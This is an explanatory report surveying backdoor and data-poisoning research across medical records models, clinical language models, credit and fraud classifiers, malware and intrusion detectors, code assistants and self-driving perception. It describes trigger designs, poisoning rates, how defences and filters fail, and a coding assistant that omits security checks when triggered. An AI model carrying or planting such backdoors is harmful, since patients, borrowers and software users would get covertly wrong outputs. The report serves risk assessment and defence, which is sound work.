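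Each record becomes a grid of 48 hours by 17 measurements, with 57% of the cells empty on average. The models also receive a map of which cells were empty, because this information improves their predictions. The trigger was a particular pattern of empty cells, generated to resemble the gaps in real records. Altering 0.4% of the training records was enough to give the attack a 98% success rate on the simplest model.

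For the other results, Joe and colleagues used the area under the precision-recall curve, which suits a task where only 11.5% of the test patients died. A perfect model scores 1 and guessing scores about 0.12. At a poisoning rate of 2%, the trigger reduced the score by up to 0.45. On records without the trigger, the backdoor reduced the score by 0.01 on average, a drop that a hospital would be unlikely to notice.

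An attack can also work when the attacker doesn't know which model the hospital uses. In *Machine Learning with Electronic Health Records is vulnerable to Backdoor Trigger Attacks*, Joe, Mehra and colleagues (2021) poisoned less than 5% of MIMIC-III data and achieved an average success rate of 97% against three types of model at once.

To set off the missing-value trigger, an attacker has to control which of the 816 cells are empty. A nurse who skips a few measurements probably couldn't reproduce the pattern, but someone with write access to the record could. The attacker can choose whether to cause a false alarm, which wastes staff time, or a missed warning, which could delay care for a dying patient. Staff at the bedside may still see that the patient is getting worse, so the danger is greater where the score alone decides who gets a bed or a specialist's attention.

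An attack through clinical notes is simpler, because the trigger can be ordinary text. *BadCLM* (2024) put a backdoor into language models that predict whether a patient will die in hospital, and the models kept their accuracy on inputs without the trigger. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes this work and gives the attack success rate as 90%.

### Language models that give clinical advice

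Attackers could plant a backdoor in a clinical language model at many points. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks* notes that developers train these models mainly on public text, and that researchers share the finished weights because training is expensive.

Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, fine-tuned commercial and open models on summaries of 1,000 patient notes from MIMIC-III. One version of each model learned from normal answers and another from harmful ones. The models then advised on 200 other patients:

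| Recommendation | GPT-4o, clean | GPT-4o, poisoned | Llama 3.3 70B, clean | Llama 3.3 70B, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 vaccine | 99.5% | 20.4% | 100.0% | 12.9% |
| Dangerous drug combination | 0.5% | 60.2% | 5.5% | 94.5% |
| MRI scan | 45.5% | 97.0% | 46.8% | 98.0% |

Yang and colleagues report that poisoned training caused little or no loss on general medical exams. Most of their comparisons show this, but on one exam, PubMedQA, GPT-4o scored 67.7% after clean training on the drug task and 61.2% after poisoned training.

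The poisoned models in the table learned from harmful answers only, a poisoning rate of 100%. Smaller shares had weaker effects, though for CT and X-ray recommendations the effect levelled off at about 75%, or 750 of the 1,000 examples. That is more than the 100 to 500 examples that Abtahi and colleagues consider sufficient. A lone employee would struggle to insert so many, but someone who controls the whole fine-tuning process could do it easily.

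These models also had no hidden trigger. They gave most patients bad advice whenever the topic came up, so a hospital that tested them on vaccines or drug combinations would have seen the bad advice. The experiment shows that poisoning can change medical advice, but it did not test whether the change can stay hidden until a trigger appears.

*SCOUT* (2025) tested triggers in medical chatbots. In seven small models, with at most about a billion weights each, the attack success rate ranged from 31% to 100%. In three small classifiers for therapy diagnosis, it was between 95% and 100%, with clean accuracy of 90% to 92%. Larger chatbots need separate tests, but it would be easy to deliver a trigger to one because a patient can put any phrase in a message.

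### Why poisoned medical data is hard to spot

Hospitals often can't pool their records, so some use federated learning. Each hospital trains a copy of a shared model on its own patients' records and sends back only the changes to the weights. This protects patients' privacy but prevents hospitals from checking each other's data for poisoned examples. *Secure yet fragile*, a 2026 study of federated models for medical images, measured attack success rates of up to 99.9% on one dataset and 100% on another when the system simply averaged the hospitals' changes. A method called FedPer reduced the rate to 0% on a third dataset but remained highly vulnerable elsewhere.

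Privacy law also discourages hospitals from searching their own records for coordinated tampering, which Abtahi and colleagues describe as a serious practical obstacle. They explain that US and EU rules allow some analysis for security, but most institutions avoid large-scale searches across identifiable patients because of the compliance risk.

Backdoors are even harder to detect statistically when a condition is rare. Suppose a hospital sees 20 cases of a rare cancer each year and a model without a backdoor misses 10% of them. By chance alone, that model would miss four or more cases in about 13% of years, so a backdoor that doubled the usual two misses would not stand out. Abtahi and colleagues point out that errors concentrated in one group of patients may also look like the health disparities that doctors already know about.

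### Clinicians and regulators

A clinician may catch an obviously wrong answer, but a language model can also give a convincing reason for it. Yang and colleagues found poisoned answers that recommended ibuprofen to patients with kidney disease and MRI scans for unconscious patients with pacemakers. A specialist would probably question both, but a tired or less experienced reader might not. Even the untampered models varied too much to give clinicians a steady norm for comparison. Before any fine-tuning, they recommended the COVID-19 vaccine to between 8% and 100% of the same patients.

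Abtahi and colleagues suggest running several different models side by side and having staff investigate when their disagreements form a pattern. They haven't tested this. They note that even expert radiologists disagree on about 3% to 5% of cases. Staff would have to tell suspicious disagreements from ordinary ones.

The Health Sector Coordinating Council, whose cybersecurity group represents more than 400 US healthcare organisations, published guidance in November 2025. According to Tamang, it calls for dedicated incident response and secure-by-design defences against model poisoning in medical devices. The US Food and Drug Administration emphasises planning model changes in advance and continuously monitoring performance, but as of late 2025, Abtahi and colleagues found no requirement to test medical AI for resistance to poisoning.

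## Hidden triggers in credit and fraud models

A bank's credit model estimates each applicant's risk from one row of a table, which contains numbers, such as income and existing debt, and categories, such as the purpose of the loan. A fraud model does much the same with card payments. A trigger can be a combination of values that are each ordinary but rarely occur together. Loan applicants supply many of the values themselves, so they may be able to enter the trigger without access to the bank's computers.

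### A loan application with and without the trigger

Suppose an invented lender trains a model on 100,000 past loans, and an attacker has altered 500 of them, a poisoning rate of 0.5%. The altered records all show a home-improvement loan, a 48-month term and seven years at the current address, and all carry the label "repaid". The lender declines anyone whose estimated risk of default is above 15%. An applicant with three missed payments applies twice, and changes only the three trigger fields the second time:

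| | First application, either model | Second application, clean model | Second application, backdoored model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Purpose | Debt consolidation | Home improvement | Home improvement |
| Term | 36 months | 48 months | 48 months |
| Years at address | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| Estimated risk of default | 38% | 34% | 4% |
| Decision | Decline | Decline | Approve |

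The clean model's estimate also falls a little, because the three fields carry some information about risk. The backdoor causes the drop from 34% to 4%.

Suppose 10% of ordinary applicants want a home-improvement loan, 8% choose 48 months and 5% have lived at their address for seven years. If these traits are independent, all three occur together in 0.10 × 0.08 × 0.05 = 0.04% of applications, or 4 in a test set of 10,000. The backdoored model approves all four. If the clean model would have correctly approved three and declined the fourth, the backdoor adds one mistake. If the clean model gets 8,200 cases right, the backdoor lowers accuracy from 82.00% to 81.99%.

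### Decision trees can learn triggers too

Financial firms often prefer decision trees to neural networks because trees are easier to explain to a regulator. A tree sorts records through yes-or-no tests, such as whether income is above £30,000, instead of using weights as a neural network does. XGBoost, a popular method, builds many small trees in turn, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. These trees can still learn a backdoor, because training favours whatever reduces the total error and a few tests can isolate a three-value trigger.

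In *Backdoor Attacks on Transformers for Tabular Data*, Pleiter, Tajalli and colleagues (2023) tested backdoor attacks on a public set of about 589,000 loan records and on three non-financial datasets. They mainly studied transformers, the type of neural network behind modern language models, but repeated the attacks on XGBoost. On the loan data, all three attacks reached a 100% success rate against XGBoost when only a very small share of the training data was poisoned.

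One attack set a single field to a value just outside its normal range, which a data check could catch. Another set three fields to their most common values, after the researchers had confirmed that no clean record contained all three. It required poisoning more of the training records, up to 3% in some tests. A third attack left every label correct and altered only records that already belonged to the target class. On the loan data, it required about twice as many poisoned records as the version with false labels, but an auditor who compared each label with the actual outcome would have found no errors.

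Clean accuracy hardly changed in any of these tests. On the loan data, it was only 66% to 67% to begin with, so a few extra errors would be especially hard to notice.

### What CatBack showed on financial data

Pleiter and colleagues put their triggers in numerical fields. In *CatBack*, Tajalli, Koffas and Picek (2026) extended the attack to categories such as occupation or marital status. They convert each category to a number, compute one shift that pushes records towards the target class, apply it to the poisoned records and convert the numbers back to categories. The shift is the same every time, but the altered records differ, so there is no fixed set of values to look for.

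The experiments used five datasets, two of them financial. One contains 284,807 card transactions, of which 0.2% are fraudulent. The other contains 11,162 records from a bank's marketing campaign, so it concerns selling to customers rather than judging their risk. The remaining three cover census incomes, forest types and particle physics, so none of the five is a loan dataset.

The four model types were XGBoost and three neural networks, called FT-Transformer, SAINT and TabNet. The attack can't compute its shift on XGBoost directly, so the researchers computed it on TabNet and trained XGBoost on the resulting poisoned data. With 2% of the records poisoned, the attack success rates on the financial datasets were:

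| Dataset and model | Random fixed values | Three common values | CatBack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card fraud, XGBoost | 100.0% | 99.97% | 99.97% |
| Card fraud, FT-Transformer | 99.99% | 99.85% | 99.98% |
| Card fraud, SAINT | 99.90% | 99.77% | 99.87% |
| Card fraud, TabNet | 99.94% | 97.26% | 95.15% |
| Marketing, XGBoost | 99.73% | 99.31% | 97.27% |
| Marketing, FT-Transformer | 96.04% | 28.84% | 99.91% |
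| Marketing, SAINT | 95.90% | 78.10% | 100.0% |
| Marketing, TabNet | 72.97% | 24.23% | 88.22% |

The middle column shows results for the method of Pleiter and colleagues. CatBack was clearly better against the three neural networks on the marketing data, but it never beat random fixed values against XGBoost. A bank that uses tree-based models therefore has to worry about crude triggers as well as sophisticated ones.

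Tajalli and colleagues also uploaded poisoned data to Vertex AI, Google's commercial service for training models. The attack succeeded 100% of the time on the card data and 97% of the time on the marketing data, and the service gave no warning about either. The success rate was at least 97% on all five datasets.

#### Which way the fraud model fails

In the card-fraud tests above, and in the one on Vertex AI, the backdoor was meant to make the model label a payment as fraud. Such a backdoor would block honest customers, whereas a thief wants fraud to pass as legitimate. Tajalli and colleagues also report success rates of 99.8% to 100% when the target label is "legitimate", but those figures are much weaker evidence than they look, because 99.8% of the payments are legitimate and a model without any backdoor would label about 99.8% of a random sample that way.

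The researchers appear to have measured success on such a mixed sample. The whole dataset has only about 500 frauds, so in a single test on frauds alone, each would count for about 0.2 percentage points, and a result such as 99.86% would be impossible. The paper gives no figure for a clean model. In one case TabNet scored 100%, but its clean accuracy was 99.83%, which is roughly what a model would get by calling every payment legitimate. The experiment shows that a trigger can make legitimate payments look fraudulent, but it doesn't establish whether a trigger can make the model accept fraudulent payments.

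#### Defences

The abstract of *CatBack* reports that four defences failed: Spectral Signatures, which looks for unusual training records; Neural Cleanse, which searches a finished model for a trigger; Beatrix, which looks for abnormal patterns in a network's internal activity; and fine-pruning, which removes little-used neurons and retrains the rest. Neural Cleanse and Beatrix missed every backdoor, and Spectral Signatures missed most.

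Fine-pruning did better than the abstract suggests. On the card data, it cut the attack's success rate for FT-Transformer to 0.15%, about the natural share of fraud, in effect removing the backdoor. For SAINT on the same data, the rate after fine-pruning was still 91.5%. Tajalli and colleagues report results for Neural Cleanse, Beatrix and fine-pruning only on neural networks, so a bank that uses XGBoost learns little from them.

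Triggers are also hard to find in financial tables because one important field can legitimately decide the outcome. In an untampered model that Pleiter and colleagues examined, changing only a loan's risk grade sent more than 90% of cases to a single class. A search for suspicious values could easily flag that field as a trigger and miss a real one spread over several fields.

### Models that read the table at the time of use

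Some newer models, called tabular foundation models, don't need training on a bank's own data because they have already learned from large numbers of other tables, many of them artificial. The bank gives the model a set of past cases with known outcomes, called the context, along with each new case. Anyone who can change the context can influence the model's next decision.

Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026), in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, planted a trigger in 10 of 2,000 context rows. The trigger worked 95.9% of the time on the model TabPFN-2.5 and 99.7% of the time on the model TabICL. The rows described network traffic, so the result shows that the method works on tables but doesn't measure how well it works on financial data.

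An insider who knows which application will arrive may not need a trigger. In *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models*, Alparslan (2026) added one copy of the target case, labelled with the wrong outcome, to the model's context. Across 30 datasets, one of them on credit cards, this reversed 53% of the correct predictions by a newer version of TabICL and 65% of those by a newer version of TabPFN. Three copies reversed almost all of them, and performance on other cases hardly changed.

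The same trick worked on two methods built from decision trees once they were trained on the altered data. It hardly affected logistic regression, the simple weighted sum used in many traditional credit scorecards. However, Alparslan tested reversals of single cases, so this doesn't show that a scorecard would resist a trigger planted in hundreds of records. With a tabular foundation model, the insider could also delete the false row after the decision, so the bank would need a record of the context used for each prediction to find out what had happened.

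### Language models and trading systems

There appears to be no measured evidence from 2025 or 2026 of backdoors in financial language models or trading systems. *Security of Autonomous LLM Agents in Agentic Commerce* (2026) describes a hypothetical agent that always buys a particular digital token when a certain phrase appears in market data. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026) and *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) cover attacks that feed trading agents false information or hidden instructions. These attacks don't depend on a backdoor.

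The nearest measurement comes from a model that makes decisions instead of writing text. In *Hidden Risks of Jev*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe a hypothetical fraud check that stops sending suspicious transfers for review when a meaningless word appears in the input. The backdoor they built wrongly sent customer-support requests to the billing team. It worked 76% to 98% of the time at a poisoning rate of 5%, and 93% to 100% at 10%. A fraud-review version may well behave similarly, but they didn't test one.

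*When AI Meets Wall Street* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a survey, lists trigger-based backdoors among seventeen kinds of attack on financial AI. The work it cites on these backdoors concerns federated learning. Zeng and colleagues also note that results are hard to reproduce because banks' data is private, and that researchers still test many defences on simplified benchmarks. The lack of published cases is therefore weak evidence that banks' own models are free of backdoors.

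### How exposed a lender is

Software vendors, data brokers, contractors and employees are best placed to insert a backdoor, because they supply the model or control the past cases it learns from. Poisoning a credit model through ordinary loan applications would be unusually expensive for an outsider, because the label on each record depends on what the borrower did. Planting 500 records marked "repaid" would mean taking out and repaying 500 loans. Poisoning a fraud model would be cheaper, because small card payments cost far less to make.

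Whether an applicant can deliver the trigger depends on which fields the trigger uses. Applicants can choose a loan's purpose and term on a form. The CatBack trigger for card payments would be much harder to deliver, because 28 of the 30 columns in that dataset are anonymised mixtures of the original fields, which a cardholder can't enter directly. An employee or supplier might be able to alter the finished table, as Tajalli and colleagues did.

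Triggering a backdoor once might get one bad loan approved or one payment blocked. The damage grows if the attacker can reuse the trigger or sell it to other applicants. A lender might take a long time to notice, since a loan approved today may not default for a year, and a few dozen extra defaults could look like ordinary bad luck.

### What limits an attacker

A lender can remove some possible triggers by checking fields against outside records, such as income against payslips and missed payments against a credit agency's file. Research on attacks against fraud detectors, cited by Nassiri and colleagues, also accounts for fields that a fraudster can't edit. But Pleiter and colleagues found that with 3% of the data poisoned, even the least effective numerical field gave a success rate close to 100% in all but one of their tests. On the loan data, less important fields often worked better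 than the most important ones for two of their three transformers. Verifying only the fields that matter most to the credit decision would therefore leave an attacker many other fields to use as triggers.

Manual review helps if reviewers also see applications that the model approved. In the fraud check that Wang and colleagues describe, the backdoor is designed to keep a transfer out of the review queue. Reviewing a random sample of approvals would avoid that problem, but a small sample would probably miss a trigger that only a few applicants use.

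Retraining does not reliably remove a backdoor. Tajalli and colleagues simulated a change in the population, such as a lender might see in a recession, and retrained their models on partly updated data. They used the census and forest datasets, not the financial ones. The attack success rate fell to 19% and 24% for TabNet but stayed at 99% and 92% for SAINT. If the poisoned records remain in the bank's history, each new model can learn the backdoor again.

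The Bank of England expects banks covered by its model risk guidance, in force since May 2024, to make sure a vendor's model meets their own validation standards, check that the vendor's data and assumptions suit their business, and monitor the results. In its 2011 guidance, for many years the American standard, the US Federal Reserve asked banks to get evidence from vendors of how they had built and tested a model, and to validate their own use of it. A vendor could still honestly supply excellent test results for a model that contains a backdoor.

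## Hidden triggers in cybersecurity models

An attacker may be able to poison a malware detector by doing little more than uploading harmless programs to a website, whereas poisoning a credit model through loan applications would require an outsider to take out loans and repay them. Security companies train their detectors partly on files from strangers, including people who write malware. These people also control what goes into the files they later send to victims, so they can deliver a trigger without first breaking into anyone's systems.

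### Where the training files come from

*Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) explains that a good malware detector needs tens to hundreds of millions of example programs. Harmless programs are hard to collect in enough variety, since they include old versions and custom software. Companies therefore buy files from threat-intelligence platforms. Anyone can submit a file to these platforms, which run it through multiple antivirus engines and label it malicious or harmless.

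An attacker who can't control the engines can still plant a backdoor. Suppose the attacker adds an unusual combination of properties to some harmless programs and submits them. The engines correctly label the programs benign, and a detector trained on them can learn to treat the combination as a sign that a program is harmless. The attacker then adds the same combination to malware to get it past the detector. Researchers call this a clean-label attack because every training label is correct.

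### Malware detectors

Severi and colleagues (USENIX Security 2021) tested this attack on Windows programs, PDF files and Android apps. The Windows dataset, EMBER, describes each program by 2,351 numbers that software can extract without running the program, such as its size. Its training set has 600,000 labelled programs, half of them malicious. The researchers trained two detectors on it, a neural network and a set of boosted decision trees.

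The test took malware that a clean detector recognised, added the trigger, and measured the percentage that the backdoored detector still recognised. Without a backdoor, this would be 100%.

| Detector | What the attacker could change | Training data altered | Triggered malware still recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows, decision trees | Any property | 1% | Under 3% |
| Windows, neural network | Any property | 1% | 5.1% |
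| Windows, decision trees | 17 properties | 1% | 55.8% to 83.2% |
| Windows, neural network | 17 properties | 1% | 41.0% to 84.6% |
| PDF | 30 properties | 1.5% | 21.1% |
| Android | Listed permissions and hardware | 2% | 42.9% |

The attack on the decision trees in the top row used only 8 of the 2,351 properties. It lowered accuracy on ordinary files by less than 0.1% on average, and false alarms hardly increased.

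The top two rows overstate the danger because many of the properties are hard to set in a working program. The researchers' editing tool could reliably change only 17 of them. When the trigger used only those 17, the detectors still recognised roughly 40% to 85% of the triggered malware, depending on the trigger. When the researchers altered 2% of the training data instead of 1%, this restricted attack on the decision trees became about as strong as the unrestricted one had been at 1%.

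It is also unclear how these percentages scale to larger training sets. One per cent of EMBER's training set is 6,000 files, but one per cent of a commercial training set of 100 million files would be a million, and a platform might well notice that many related submissions.

#### Filtering the training files

Severi and colleagues tried three ways of finding the poisoned files before training. The best was an isolation forest, which looks for examples that are easy to separate from the rest. Against the more conspicuous triggers, it removed all 6,000 poisoned files and restored recognition of triggered malware to at least 99%. It also discarded about 4% to 5% of the harmless files, which a company could probably accept. Another filter discarded about a third of the harmless files and still missed many poisoned ones.

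The isolation forest worked only when the researchers restricted it to the 32 properties that mattered most to the detector. Using all the properties, it found about 1% of the poisoned files. It also failed against triggers made of values that often occur together in harmless programs, removing only 204 of the 6,000 poisoned files in one test and 175 in another. However, those triggers were weak enough that the detectors recognised 83% to 85% of the malware carrying them even without a filter, so an attacker had to choose between a strong trigger and a well-hidden one.

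Newer work suggests that attackers no longer face much of a trade-off between effectiveness and stealth. Utomo, Okamoto and colleagues repeated the attack on two later versions of EMBER, altering 1% of the training data (*Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors*, 2026). Conspicuous triggers worked 98% to 99% of the time, but an isolation forest removed nearly all the poisoned examples. On the 2024 data, a less conspicuous trigger worked 98.9% of the time, and the filter removed only 10.3% of the poisoned examples.

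The attack's success depended heavily on which harmless files carried the trigger. When Utomo and colleagues picked those files at random, no trigger worked more than 17.4% of the time on the 2024 data. They changed only the numbers that describe each program, not the programs themselves, and tested only decision trees. They don't report how well the attack worked after filtering, which matters most to a company that filters its data.

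General research on backdoor defences offers limited help here. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 defence papers in *The Last Line of Defense* and found that more than 73% of the defences had been tested on one of two small image datasets. Few of the papers considered clean-label attacks, the kind that suits malware.

### Intrusion detectors

An intrusion detector looks for attacks in network traffic. It often works from flow records, which summarise a connection by its duration, number of packets and similar measurements. The attacker generates the traffic and so controls some of those measurements.

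Spelter, Loevenich and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection*, poisoned a neural network that classifies flow records. They report that altering 0.001% of the training data is enough for a highly effective backdoor. For password-guessing attacks, however, the success rate was only 28% at that level, rising to 79% at 0.002% and 100% at 0.005%, which would be 500 records in a training set of 10 million. Triggers that combined two measurements generally needed even less altered data. Accuracy on ordinary traffic stayed at about 97%.

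The team then removed the neurons that responded most to the trigger and retrained the network briefly on clean data. This cut the success rate to between 1% and 3% at four of five poisoning levels, but left it at 26% at the fifth. To find the trigger, they compared the suspect network with one trained on a small trusted dataset. The poisoned measurement came first in two of the three rankings they describe and second in the other. All the results come from one dataset and one type of network.

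Researchers from the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, Oslo and Edinburgh tested a different neural network in *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths* (Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026). Their trigger was an unusual value in one packet setting. They put it in 1% of the training records and relabelled the malicious ones among them as benign. The backdoored network correctly identified 91.3% of malicious records without the trigger and 5.2% with it. When the trigger used two settings, the network missed every malicious record.

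Overall accuracy hides most of this damage because about 97% of the records were benign. With the one-setting trigger in every record, the network still classified 97.8% of them correctly, compared with 99.3% without the trigger. A security team should therefore look at the share of attacks detected as well as overall accuracy.

Høyheim and colleagues found the trigger by measuring how much each setting contributed to each "benign" verdict and grouping similar records. One group contained 3,233 records, all with the same odd value. After they removed the network connections that this value used, the model again caught 90.9% of malicious records containing the trigger. The method needs data that contains the trigger, so it can't help a buyer who receives only the finished model. It also can't distinguish a planted backdoor from a shortcut that the model learned by itself, so an analyst has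 to judge whether the setting is a sensible reason to call traffic safe.

### TrojAI's cybersecurity rounds

TrojAI gave detection teams collections of clean and backdoored security models and asked them to tell which were which. Reese and colleagues describe four tasks:

| Task | What the model read | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise malicious PDFs | 135 numbers, such as the page count | Chosen values for 3 to 30 of the numbers |
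| Recognise malicious Android apps | A list of the app's features | A combination of requested permissions and hardware |
| Recognise traffic that controls hacked computers | The start of a network session, converted to a small grey image | Chosen bytes in the content of the messages |
| Identify the tool used to compress or disguise malware | The raw bytes of a Windows program | An extra section of bytes |

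In the first three tasks, the trigger was meant to make malicious input look harmless. In the fourth, it made the model more likely to name the wrong tool, which could mislead an analyst but wouldn't by itself let malware through. The organisers limited the triggers to changes that should keep the file or network packet usable.

Detectors did not do consistently better or worse on these models than on image models. The ROC-AUC scores below come from three detection methods:

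| Detection method | Security models | Image models |
|---|---|---|
| Summary statistics of the weights | 0.99, 0.99 and 0.72 in three malware rounds | 0.75 on object detection |
| Distribution of the weights | 0.67 on PDFs | 0.68 on classification, 0.88 on object detection |
| How the weights would change in response to possible triggers | 0.91 on PDFs | 0.90 on classification, 0.51 on a harder object-detection round |

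The scores of 0.99 are less reassuring than they look because the method behind them learned from labelled examples of clean and backdoored models. Many of the security models were also small, which makes a backdoor easier to find. While preparing the Android round, the organisers tried existing detection methods. The best scored 0.87 overall but only 0.62 against triggers designed to blend in.

All the models in these rounds were neural networks, so the scores don't apply to the decision trees that Severi et al. and Utomo et al. attacked.

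### How much a trigger gains the attacker

Outsiders can submit files to a platform or publish a poisoned dataset that a security team downloads. Severi and colleagues consider a dishonest training contractor less likely in this field than elsewhere, because security companies usually control their own training. The main difficulty in delivering the trigger is adding it to malware without breaking the malware.

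Activating the trigger once may be enough to let an intruder into a network. The attacker can also reuse the trigger in new malware and against every customer of the same detector, until the company retrains the detector on clean data.

Companies often use these detectors to check a program before it runs. Whether other defences stop the attack depends partly on whether they still inspect a file after the detector labels it benign.

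A sandbox is a sealed-off environment for running a program and observing what it does. For each detector, Severi and colleagues tried to add triggers to 100 harmless and 100 malicious programs. Some programs were unsuitable, usually because they were already too large. The researchers then ran the altered files in a sandbox. Every altered harmless program kept its benign label, but only 61% to 66% of the altered malicious ones kept their malicious behaviour. A sandbox could still catch the working malware, because the trigger changes how the file looks to the detector rather than what the program does.

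Signature scanners look for patterns from known malware. They may still recognise known malware with a trigger added if the matching part is unchanged, but they have no pattern for new malware. Human analysts mostly investigate alerts, so they would probably miss the attack itself, but they could notice its consequences, such as stolen data leaving the network.

### Assistants that write code

A backdoor in a code-writing assistant mainly harms people who never use the assistant. It makes the assistant write code that works but contains a flaw the attacker can exploit later. Suppose a developer asks for a web page that looks up a customer's orders. The assistant normally writes code that checks who is asking, but it leaves out the check when the trigger is present. The page works correctly when the developer tests it with their own account, but any visitor can read any customer's orders.

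Developers can supply the trigger by accident, so the attacker may not need to. In the 2024 Sleeper Agents experiments, the trigger for vulnerable code was the year given in the prompt. Reese and colleagues also describe a way to edit a language model's weights so that a whole subject, such as computer science, acts as the trigger. Their example is of a model ignoring its safety training, so it doesn't show how well a subject could trigger vulnerable code.

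The publisher of the underlying language model or a company that fine-tunes it could plant such a backdoor. Outsiders could try to plant one through public code, which developers of these assistants commonly use for training. The model learns to predict the next part of the text, not a label from an antivirus engine, so whoever writes the code also supplies the answer the model is trained to give.

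If a backdoor in a coding assistant activates even once, it can put a flaw in a product with many users, and other developers may copy the flawed code into their own projects. Replacing the assistant stops the backdoor from adding new flaws but doesn't fix code the assistant has already written.

Code review, automated security scanners and attempts to break into the finished product can all catch vulnerable code without anyone knowing the trigger. They can find a flaw whether it came from a backdoor, a mistake by the assistant or a human programmer's error, so finding one doesn't prove that the assistant has a backdoor. A company would have stronger grounds for suspicion if the same kind of flaw kept appearing in one project or after a particular date, but rarely otherwise. TrojAI's cybersecurity rounds included no code-writing models, so a company can't use their detection scores to judge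 whether its assistant is safe.

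## Hidden triggers in self-driving systems

An attacker can deliver a trigger to a self-driving car by leaving an object at the roadside for the car's cameras to film, without having to get a file to the victim as with malware. The cameras capture the object in many images, from changing distances and angles and in whatever light there is. Many published experiments use still images and leave out most of these conditions.

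### From sensors to steering

A typical driving system works in stages. Cameras record images, and many vehicles also have lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses and produces a cloud of points. Object detectors find cars, people and signs in this data, and a lane detector finds the lane boundaries. Other software tracks the objects and predicts where they will go. A planner then chooses the car's path. Some newer systems replace several stages with a single model that turns sensor data into driving actions. Others use a vision-language model, which takes in images and text and can describe a scene or recommend a manoeuvre.

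Researchers have put backdoors into camera and lidar object detectors, lane detectors, vision-language models and agents that drive a simulated car. Of the experiments described here, only those on lane detection let the backdoored model steer a physical vehicle.

### Lane detection

In *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2022), Han, Yang and colleagues used two traffic cones as the trigger, one upright and the other lying beside it, near the edge of the neighbouring lane. They searched common traffic datasets and didn't find this arrangement, so it should rarely occur by accident.

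They added the cones to between 20 and 100 of the 3,626 training images in a public road dataset and redrew a lane boundary in each so that it led the wrong way. They then trained four lane detectors of different designs. On 50 still images with the cones, they measured the angle between the correct direction of travel and the direction implied by the detected lanes:

| Lane detector | Clean model | 20 images poisoned | 100 images poisoned |
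|---|---|---|---|
| SCNN | 1.2° | 22.3° | 24.6° |
| LaneATT | 0.9° | 24.6° | 25.4° |
| UltraFast | 0.8° | 15.8° | 20.8° |
| PolyLaneNet | 3.1° | 23.4° | 24.6° |

Twenty images are 0.55% of the training set, and for three of the four detectors, adding more made little difference. Accuracy on images without the cones hardly changed. A car that drove 10 metres at 24° off course would end up about 4 metres to the side, more than the width of a typical lane.

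The team also tried the attack on two real vehicles, an unmanned ground vehicle and a Baidu Apollo test vehicle, in a car park and on an ordinary road. In one run, the lane detector reported a right turn as a left turn, and the ground vehicle turned left and hit roadside trees. Han and colleagues show examples like this but give no success rate for the vehicles, so it isn't clear how often the attack would work on them.

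In *Towards Robust Physical-world Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested a backdoor on a small robot car that drove at 1 km/h along a straight indoor track. The trigger was mud-like spots on the road or the camera lens. In 20 trials per condition, the car left its lane in 90% to 95% of runs with mud stickers on the track and 75% to 85% with a dirty lens. Without either, the same car left its lane in 5% to 10% of runs. At that speed, the camera had far longer to film each sticker than it would have on a real road.

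### Object detection

A backdoored object detector can mislabel an object, like the stop sign in *BadNets*. It can also report objects that aren't there or miss real ones, according to *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026).

Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026), in *BadDet+*, trained four detectors to miss any traffic sign with a blue square on it. They tested the detectors on still images, first with squares added digitally and then with photographs of real signs that had the square on them. The share of signs that vanished was:

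| Detector | Digital square | Photographed square | Best data-only attack, photographed square |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 93.8% | 59.6% | 15.4% |
| Faster R-CNN | 94.9% | 62.0% | 7.7% |
| DINO | 97.8% | 85.2% | 70.3% |
| YOLOv5 | 93.0% | 65.6% | 50.7% |

The attack was 13 to 34 percentage points less successful on photographs than on edited images. It also required the attacker to control the training. Dunnett and colleagues poisoned half of the data and added a penalty to the training error whenever a detector recognised a marked sign. The right-hand column shows the best of three attacks that changed only the data. Adding more poison to those attacks either helped little or badly damaged ordinary accuracy.

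The square alone probably hides few signs. One of the data-only attacks failed almost completely on Faster R-CNN, which still found 99.5% of the photographed signs with the square on them.

Attacks that change a sign's label have another weakness, because a detector can give the same sign two labels. With an older attack called BadDet, Faster R-CNN gave 94% of the photographed signs the attacker's label, but it also gave 99% of them the correct label. A planner receiving both labels might still stop the car, so the 94% success rate overstates the danger.

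In *Mirage*, Parsons and Li (2026) made a lidar detector label pedestrians and cyclists as cars. They poisoned 0.5% of the training data without changing any labels, and the attack succeeded 73% of the time. The trigger was a cluster of 250 points they digitally added to recorded scans. They leave open whether a physical object would work as well. A pedestrian mislabelled as a car is still an obstacle, but the planner may wrongly predict how the person will move.

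### Models that plan or advise

Attacks can also target the driving decision itself. *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (2025) simulated attacks on five agents that had learned to drive from recorded data. The trigger was the movement of one or more nearby cars. In one example, the backdoored agent suddenly turned left when the other cars followed the attacker's chosen pattern. The researchers trained the backdoor to respond only to the exact pattern, so traffic is unlikely to trigger it by chance and reveal it. An attacker on a real road would have to drive that pattern precisely in traffic.

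An attacker can use text as well as images to trigger a backdoor in a vision-language model. *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes an attack that uses graffiti in the scene and text triggers that involve more than one language. On DriveVLM-Large, it succeeded 90% of the time on average at a poisoning rate of 2.5%, with a false positive rate of 0%. These figures describe the model's outputs, so they don't show how a car acting on them would behave. A passer-by could paint the graffiti, but would also need a way to get text into the model's instructions.

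*FIGhost* (2025) uses fluorescent ink on traffic signs as a backdoor trigger. According to the paper, most research on physical backdoors has targeted object detectors, and little has covered vision-language models.

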